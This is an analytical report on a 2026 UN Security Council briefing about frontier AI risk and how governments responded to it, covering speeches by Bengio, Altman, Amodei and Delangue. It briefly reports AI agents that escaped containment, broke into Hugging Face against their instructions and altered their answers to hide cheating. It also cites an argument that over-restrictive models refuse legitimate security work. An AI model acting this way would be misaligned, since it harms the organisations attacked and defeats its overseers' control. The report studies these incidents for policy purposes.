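*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* opens with incidents in which agents escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Bengio told members that a person who did these things would have committed crimes. He said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks, "yet offer no convincing technical solutions".

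He knew that many people suspected a marketing stunt and said he understood their distrust, but that many independent experts had validated the evidence of how the agents behaved. This answers doubts about the incidents well, because a government can read METR's investigation without deciding whether it trusts Altman. The answer is weaker on predictions about the future. The evidence shows that agents broke into a company, but Bengio also told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" and extraordinarily severe, while acknowledging that the future remained uncertain and debated.

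He disagreed with the companies about the race between them. They had described themselves as trapped in it, and he told governments not to accept this. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He then warned the Council not to count on them doing so.

If governments must act because competition leaves companies no choice, as Guterres argued, a sceptic can ask why a frightened executive doesn't just stop. Bengio's version avoids this difficulty because he thought governments must act precisely because executives could stop and probably would not. Governments regulate a factory that poisons a river for the same reason, whether or not they believe the owner's complaints about competitors.

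Bengio's claim is truer of the companies as a group than of any one of them, because they could choose together to end the race but no company could end it alone.

He asked for the strictest rules of the four speakers. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train, and then that it was safe to deploy. Governments would license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, with the burden of proof on the company. But if Bengio is right that nobody has a convincing technical solution, a strict regulator would have to refuse the licence. The proposal might therefore amount to a pause on the most capable systems until researchers found one, though he did not call it a pause.

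He also wanted compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a reason to take care before anything went wrong. This could work for break-ins and stolen data, which cyber insurers already cover, but it would work much less well for a global catastrophe, because insurers have no past cases to base premiums on and could not pay the claims. Many governments cap the liability of nuclear operators for much the same reason.

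Finally, he asked for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and a common definition of an incident. Without a definition, one company might report every agent that reached an outside website while another reported only those that did damage, making the more honest company look more dangerous.

### What Altman proposed

Altman told the Council that he largely agreed with Bengio, who had listed three threats: misuse, concentrated power and loss of control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman saw two main threats, losing control of the future to AI and letting AI concentrate power in too few hands. To show how capable the technology had become, he cited OpenAI's announcement that month that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a million-dollar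 prize.

He feared that such systems could move faster than institutions could respond. People might then be unable to follow events or step in when they needed to, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026).

Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, even a 0.1% chance means about eight million expected deaths, since about eight billion people are alive. But no developer can prove that the risk is zero, so anyone who took his principle literally would have to stop training frontier models.

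He proposed a looser rule for companies, under which they should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. Bengio wanted independent experts to judge that case. Altman wanted common standards for testing models, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. The accounts of Altman's speech do not mention anyone with the power to reject OpenAI's case as too weak.

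He also asked for fast incident reports and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. If an agent found a flaw in software that power stations use, their operators could learn of it before other attackers did.

Altman seems to have expected the charge of regulatory capture. He said that standards should not lock in the leading companies, and that they should support developers who publish their models as well as those who keep them private. This is hard to achieve. OpenAI had published its own proposal for standards the day before, and a company that offers governments a first draft of the rules it is asking for gains influence, even when its intentions are good.

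His most quoted line was that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted democratic processes and governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions. This was an odd principle to put to the Security Council, where China and Russia hold vetoes, because it supports national laws in democracies more clearly than it supports Council decisions.

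### What Amodei proposed

Amodei told members that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. He warned that people might misuse it, for example to make biological weapons, or that its abilities might grow faster than developers' ability to control them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) has the fullest account of his proposals.

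He suggested that governments start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids states to develop such weapons by any means, so they would give up almost nothing and would likely agree, but the ban would also achieve less. It would matter more if it obliged governments to make AI companies block such uses, since the person Amodei worries about may be a terrorist who ignores treaties.

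The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Amodei's second proposal was meant to prevent this kind of cheating in AI. States would build systems to evaluate what frontier models can do and verify that others kept their commitments. This would be much harder to negotiate than the ban, because inspectors would need to examine products that companies and governments regard as valuable secrets.

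His third proposal combined common global standards for testing models with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security. The notification system had the best immediate prospects. Before a visit to Washington by China's president that week, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press).

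These requests suited the audience better than those Anthropic made on 12 September, when its head of policy asked Washington to block advanced chip sales to China. The accounts of Amodei's testimony do not mention chips. His proposals in New York also burdened Anthropic's rivals less, so listeners worried about the company's motives had less to object to.

He also said Anthropic believed it had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The report also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since their chief executives called for pacing. The releases make the calls for restraint look less convincing, but they do not prove that the executives were insincere, because a company can sell a model it has already trained and still slow down the next one.

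### What the executives conceded about the race

Altman agreed with Bengio on the point where Bengio had been most critical. He said OpenAI did not believe it was "locked in a race" that prevented it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down by itself before and would do so again. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new release safe.

These promises contradict the usual explanation of why developers need governments. In February, Anthropic had blamed competition when it stopped treating its promise to pause as binding. Seven months later, its chief executive told the Council that the company would slow down whenever safety required it. The two positions could be consistent if Anthropic thought it could manage short delays but not an open-ended pause. However, neither executive gave a test for when his company had to slow down, so outsiders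 could not tell whether it had broken its promise.

Amodei gave a better reason for government action, saying that whatever Anthropic did, managing the risks was "ultimately bigger than any one company". A government can accept this and still expect Anthropic to be careful on its own. It needs rules for developers who don't promise to be careful, including those who did not come to New York.

### Delangue, whose company the agents attacked

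Delangue was the only executive there whose company had suffered an AI attack, and he was the least alarmed. Reuters reported that he told members about the attack but thought it mattered more that his company had also used AI to defend itself. He warned against stories based on fear, and thought science-fiction images and talk of AI as if it were human should not drive decisions.

He said Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A model that refuses to examine malicious code in case the user is a hacker will also refuse a security engineer trying to stop one, so safeguards can harm the people they are supposed to protect. This is a practical objection to judging models by how often they refuse, and neither Bengio's nor Altman's proposals address it directly.

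Delangue thought the biggest risk was an unequal distribution of powerful AI. Attackers might have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries better systems than everyone else. He recommended open-source tools to spread it more widely. His company would benefit, since its business is hosting downloadable models. Attackers can also download these models and remove the safety restrictions, so wider access helps defenders only if they use it at least as well as attackers do.

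He also wanted a duty to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, other organisations could use the traces to see how the agents got in and close the same gaps. Publishing the traces immediately could also show other attackers how to get in, so Altman's secure channels might be safer until everyone had fixed the fault.

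All four speakers asked for some form of incident disclosure, the only specific measure they all requested. Delangue supported it even though he did not accept the most dire forecasts.

### How the permanent members replied

| Speaker | Response to the warning | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Miliband, Britain | Accepted it | Global safety standards |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Accepted it | Common rules within the UN |
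| Russia's deputy ambassador | Accepted the need for human control | Controls that each country sets for itself |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Denied that it justified a pause | No new global governance |
| Fu Cong, China | Mostly turned to access and rival blocs | Shared governance and open-source models |

Miliband, the British foreign secretary, used the executives' testimony most directly. He said they were telling governments "in stark terms" that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added.

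Guterres had asked governments to listen to developers because of where developers work. Miliband asked them to listen because what the developers said was true, but a government needs other evidence to know that. Britain had some evidence because its own AI institute had been testing frontier models for almost three years. A country without such an institute could accept his reason only as far as it trusted the executives or Britain.

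Barrot compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is just the kind of image Delangue wanted to keep out of the discussion. He also compared it to the atom at the start of the nuclear age, arguing that the world had to regulate AI, as it had the atom, to get the most from it and avoid the worst. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, he wanted AI's abilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. This position is very close to Guterres's responsible pacing.

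The history of nuclear regulation is less encouraging than Barrot made it sound. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission on controlling atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work only in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, when five countries already had nuclear weapons. Barrot has since written that regulating AI will take time too, though he called the effort irreversible.

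Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him as saying that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

A year earlier, Kratsios had told the Council that existential risk was an ideological fixation. The remarks that reporters quoted in 2026 were milder and objected to the remedy. But much of that objection did not apply to what the executives had proposed. Neither Altman nor Amodei had asked for a pause, and countries could adopt common tests or notify each other of incidents without a world authority. The objection was stronger against Bengio's licensing system, which would need someone with the power to refuse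 licenses.

His position also mattered more than any other member's. OpenAI and Anthropic had just told the Council that they should not make the most important decisions alone, and their own government opposed sharing those decisions with other countries more firmly than any other government did.

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes him warning against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" that forced others to take sides, and complaining about unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, a Chinese strength. Delangue's story about the Chinese model had just illustrated their usefulness.

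Fu was responding more to American trade policy than to the briefers. Open models reduce a country's dependence on American suppliers, but they don't by themselves keep an agent under human control. China did call for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) noted. This put it closer to Barrot than to Kratsios on whether countries should govern AI together, though it gave a different reason.

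Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must first of all keep control of what AI does. He wanted each state to decide on its own controls and international talks to proceed by consensus between governments, which would let any country block a rule. Such talks would exclude the executives, so he was in effect also objecting to including them in meetings like this one.

Russia's actions fit poorly with its concern about human control. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that in August a Russian drone autonomously made a targeting decision that killed three Ukrainians. The agency wrote only that the drone had "seemingly" used AI. If Toyama is right, letting countries set their own controls may result in very few.

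### Elected members and developing countries

News reports quoted few of the Council's ten elected members. One of those quoted was Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, who said during the week that governments must not let "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe tomorrow. In that remark he accepted the warning but left open who should act and how.

Pakistan, Panama and Somalia also held elected seats. In the 2025 debate, Panama had asked for independent audits of AI developers, and Somalia for global standards and fairer access. Altman and Amodei were now also asking for common standards, but their proposals dealt mainly with testing and incidents. A country without its own laboratories would still need money and trained people to use the results. Delangue came closest to such countries' concerns when he warned of a gap between a few countries and the rest of the world.

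### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain was due to lead the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Miliband told the Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards to make development safe. He also wanted AI companies to be more open and governments to be better prepared to prevent accidents.

The G20 has some advantages over the Council. It includes India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as well as the five permanent members, and it has experience with technical standards. In 2009, when Britain last chaired the group, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board. The board's members agree on standards for banks, and national regulators apply them. A similar body for AI could agree on tests for frontier models and leave enforcement to each country. That might answer part of the Russian and American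 objections.

But the G20 also works by consensus, so moving the discussion there would not get around Washington's refusal. Most African countries have no seat of their own and would depend on the African Union to speak for them. The 2009 agreement also came after a financial crash had cost every member a great deal of money, whereas Miliband was asking governments to agree before a disaster.

### What the Council could do next

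The meeting was a briefing, at which invited experts speak and members respond, and none of the news reports mentions a resolution or an agreed statement. To bind states on AI, the Council would normally first have to find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. *Aware but Unwired* points out that members have barely worked out how this article applies to AI. They are used to dealing with states and armed groups, but the attacker in July was a company's software acting against instructions.

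The Center on International Cooperation concluded that a new Council body for AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than they currently have. It recommended smaller steps, such as regular expert briefings and attention to AI in the Council's work on particular conflicts. Regular briefings would at least let members ask Altman and Amodei whether they had slowed down as promised.

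Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI, but that nobody had shut it out of them yet.

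## How governments responded by December 2026

Donald Trump addressed the General Assembly less than an hour after Guterres on 22 September 2026 and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Three days later, the White House announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. In November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start writing rules on autonomous weapons, and Guterres told the Security Council that accountability had to extend to the companies that build AI. He was still asking states to work towards the AI risk management framework he had proposed in September.

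### Trump's answer to the warnings

On 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, Trump played down the industry leaders' concerns. He said the United States already had guardrails that let it regulate and prosecute AI companies, according to Slodkowski's Reuters story of 16 September. He had also said that China would benefit from people casting doubt on AI.

Both remarks are consistent with believing that AI could be dangerous. A president could accept most of Amodei's essay and still think that existing law was enough, or that slowing down would help China more than anyone else. At the Assembly, Trump went further and repeated his view that AI safety warnings are a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), a Reuters story.

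Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) quotes the passage at length. In much of it, Trump attacks the people who give the warnings. He said they were the "same group of people" who had predicted that "we'll all be dead in 12 years because of global warming", and he also blamed them for several political hoaxes. He implied that they had been wrong about the climate, so nobody should believe them about AI.

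Failed predictions are a fair reason to trust someone less, but Trump got the record wrong. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traced the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report. The report warned that the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming, not that everyone would die. Studies now suggest that the world will pass that limit within the next few years, so the forecast has held up well.

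Trump's description also fits the developers badly. Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call ten days earlier, had spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the 2024 election. In the passage on AI, Trump named no company or executive and did not explain why people who sell AI would warn the public about it. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) contrasted his speech with Altman's and Amodei's requests for regulation and pacing. Trump's remarks on 14 September came closer to answering those requests.

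He also did not discuss the Scientific Panel's evidence in that passage. The Panel had just issued a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, and Borenstein reports that it warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

Trump's main reason for wanting AI to grow was competition. Moyo quoted him as saying, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." He told the Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. If leadership in AI decides which country prevails, even a short delay could put a country at a serious disadvantage, and a government would want strong evidence of danger before accepting one.

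However, the developers' warnings cast doubt on the value of winning, because a country gains nothing by building a system nobody can control. Trump's argument is also much weaker against a joint slowdown than against a unilateral one. If the United States and China slowed equally, and each could check on the other, the United States would keep its lead.

Trump's last reason was that American law enforcement could handle any trouble. He promised to be careful, and said that the Justice Department had already acted "very powerfully" and that other agencies would "rein things in" if they had to. Prosecution might work against a company that knowingly broke the law. But the main American law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. Prosecutors also usually act after the harm,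 when a court can still order compensation for stolen data but could do nothing about an irreversible catastrophe.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both Guterres and Trump. He told Borenstein that one had turned AI into a science-fiction film and the other into a nonissue, when the interesting debate was over which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control. The criticism fits Trump's speech better than Guterres's. Guterres did talk about killer robots, but he also asked for shared testing and shared information about new risks, though he gave few details.

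### What other leaders told the Assembly

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said countries had to "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", according to Global Times. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to independently examine the systems it used. He also wanted more international cooperation on AI in space, defence and cybersecurity.

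Macron's case for auditing doesn't depend on whether AI companies are honest, which makes it easier to defend than an appeal to their warnings. But while anyone can test a model that its developer has published for download, auditors can examine a private model thoroughly only if the company gives them access. The European Union could make access a condition of selling in its market, but a company might leave a small country that tried the same thing.

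Macron's other aims would make a slowdown harder. He acknowledged that a global race to build frontier AI was under way and said France intended to take part. Each new competitor is another company that must agree before the others feel safe slowing down.

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil blamed the companies, saying a few of them were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said it would be an "unforgivable historical omission" to leave big technology companies and AI unregulated. Lula's description of developers as the cause of the problem and Guterres's earlier description of them as people worth listening to can both be accurate. Lula's complaint about bypassing the UN applied less to Altman and Amodei a day later, when they briefed the Security Council.

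South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned instead that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it, and promised a global AI hub that would bring development banks, companies and universities together. Alexander Stubb of Finland wanted people to stay "in the driver's seat". He told the Assembly, "We can compete, cooperate or slow down," and chose cooperation. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told business leaders on the sidelines that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards.

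African governments also spoke about AI elsewhere that week. Liberia's ambassador, for example, warned of the consequences of hesitation. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, raised a concern that many African governments share when he closed the debate on 28 September. He said AI governance had to respond to developing countries and avoid a new divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

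None of these national leaders cited AI developers' warnings in the remarks that reporters quoted from the general debate. The clearest use of those warnings by a national government came from Miliband at the Security Council the next day.

The leaders of more than 20 countries also warned that AI's development could outpace people's ability to control it, in a joint call for binding safety measures, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* (2026). But the United States and China, whose governments have authority over most frontier developers, did not sign.

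### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most concrete step that week involved the two governments that had not signed, the United States and China. On 20 September, two days before Guterres spoke, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affected national security, for Trump and Xi to consider at their summit. The proposal came out of talks on a US-China dialogue about AI, according to Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026).

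The U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Washington over three days and accepted the idea. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, while the Chinese government said it would happen in November.

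The two texts use different names for the technology. Trump had told the Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The White House then announced a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced one for "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. Specialists use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people, so an official who read the American text in that sense might think the channel did not cover existing agents, which caused the incidents of 2026.

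The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's permission, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for an attack by the American government and retaliate. American officials could use the channel to tell them quickly what had happened and how to stop the agent.

They might not believe the message, though, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one. Washington would need to supply evidence, such as the step-by-step agent records that Delangue wanted companies to share. It would also have to know about the incident, either because a company had reported it or because officials had found out for themselves. The announcement of the channel does not define an incident or specify what companies must report.

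ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but some experts thought the smaller steps were important. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an attempt to make stability between the two countries last through regular contacts between officials.

Trump rejected global control of AI on Tuesday and accepted a bilateral agreement by Friday, so he evidently objected to international institutions and limits on development, not to all cooperation. His government also wanted a way to report incidents, even though he called the safety warnings a hoax. Some of his officials may have taken the risk of runaway agents seriously, or they may have been thinking of ordinary cyberattacks in which people use AI, since the proposal covered any AI incident that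 affected national security.

Xi took a more measured tone during the visit and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments probably agreed on the channel so quickly because they can warn each other about accidents even if they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

The channel partly meets one of Guterres's requests to the leading AI powers, that they share information on new safety risks. It is for incidents, so a company that found a dangerous ability in a model before anything went wrong might have nothing to report through it.

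### The framework in the General Assembly

The Assembly could act on Guterres's framework without American permission, because no country has a veto there and a majority could pass a resolution asking for negotiations. After the general debate, most of the detailed drafting moved to the Assembly's six main committees, which work from October to December.

The framework had made little progress by late November. On 23 November, in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop it within a year, and the next day he again spoke of working towards it. His wording suggests that the Assembly had not yet set it up.

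Nine weeks is very little time for the UN, so the delay alone doesn't show that states had rejected the idea. But American opposition is a particular problem for the framework because its independent overseers would need access to companies that are mostly American, which a majority vote at the UN cannot give them. They would also need money, and in his speech Trump praised the budget cuts and staff reductions that the UN had made under American pressure.

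The year after the Barbados appeal ends in November 2027, almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office. His successor will have to decide how hard to press the appeal, and may care less about AI.

### The decision on autonomous weapons

Governments made more progress on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion among governments, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text.

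The two-year timetable was faster than the five-year path the United States had proposed, but governments at the conference put off the hardest decision, whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States wanted the agreement to be non-binding, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

If a state breaks its obligations under a treaty, other states can demand an explanation or take countermeasures. A non-binding text would still give armies a common standard, and some governments might follow it out of shame, but it would do much less to restrain a country that expected to win a war with autonomous weapons.

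Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but even the experts' draft is not due until about two years after that. Three days after the Geneva decision of 21 November, Xinhua reported, he again called for governments to urgently launch negotiations on a binding instrument, which suggests he did not think the decision had done so.

Developers' warnings probably had little to do with this decision. The talks began in 2013, long before ChatGPT, and the case for human control over killing rests on the laws of war and on who is accountable for a death. An army could cause the harm even with an AI system that worked as its maker intended.

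### Developers as parties to be regulated

Guterres treated AI companies differently in his speech to the Security Council on 24 November than in his September address. He named an "uncontrolled race, driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry" as one of three risks to peace. Xinhua's detailed account of the speech does not mention developers' warnings. In it, the companies appear as builders who must answer for what they make, competitors in the race, and owners of platforms that should detect disinformation campaigns.

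In September Guterres had quoted developers as witnesses to the danger, but by November he was talking about them mainly as parties to be regulated. He had already expressed the second view in January, when he warned the Assembly against leaving algorithms to a handful of companies, and his September address also blamed technology without accountability. The occasion explains much of the change, since the November debate was about resolving conflicts, and AI in targeting is more relevant to that than an engineer's fear of losing control. The Council had also heard from Altman and Amodei in person two months earlier, so its members had little need to hear developers' views from Guterres.

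When he cited developers as witnesses, governments had to ask whether they were sincere or were selling something. That question matters much less for his November argument, where the aim is to hold a company responsible. American courts let one side use the other side's own statements against it, even if those statements served the speaker's interests at the time. In the same way, a regulator could tell Anthropic that it had publicly described a danger from its products and now had to show what it was doing about it. If the company had exaggerated the danger to impress investors, it would have to bear the consequences.

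Accountability can also discourage warnings, because a company that expects regulators to quote its statements back to it has a reason to say less. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by giving some protection to pilots and engineers who report mistakes, while still punishing serious misconduct. AI rules would need a similar balance if governments wanted both honest incident reports and penalties for carelessness.

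Guterres wanted the makers of AI held to the same standard as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. In those industries, governments often acted only after people had died. In 1962, for example, the United States began requiring proof that new medicines work, after the sedative thalidomide, sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Guterres was asking governments to act before AI caused similar harm.

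The three industries also show where Guterres and Trump disagreed. Both said that AI companies should answer to the law, but Trump relied on prosecutors who step in after something goes wrong. Aviation regulators investigate crashes too, but manufacturers must also pass their inspections before a new airliner can carry passengers. The common methods Guterres proposed for evaluating and verifying risks would move AI closer to that system. He could not create it himself, because inspectors get their powers from national law, and the United States, which had the most to inspect, had refused to accept global rules.

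### What can be traced to the speech

Governments took most of these steps for reasons that existed before 22 September, as their dates show.

| Step | How it began | Connection with Guterres's address |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefing by AI executives, 23 September | A French source announced the plan on 14 September | Already under way |
| Joint call by leaders of more than 20 countries | They issued it by the day of the address | Too early to be a response |
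| US-China incident channel, 25 September | Washington had proposed it by 20 September | Already under way |
| Decision on autonomous weapons, 21 November | Governments had discussed the subject since 2013 | Already under way |
| Appeal for a framework within a year, 23 November | Guterres proposed the framework in the address | Direct, but the appeal was his own |

Guterres himself took the only step that clearly grew out of the speech. The speech may still have influenced officials privately, for example by making it easier for a diplomat in Geneva or Washington to argue for a compromise, but outsiders could not distinguish that influence from the effect of the summer's incidents.

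The number of governments talking about AI is a poor measure of Guterres's influence too. Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised AI in the 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, and that fewer had mentioned climate change or human rights. The 2022 debate took place in September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a steep rise was likely whatever Guterres said. Delegations also usually prepare their speeches before they hear his. And the 128 included both leaders who asked for data centres and leaders who feared losing control of AI.
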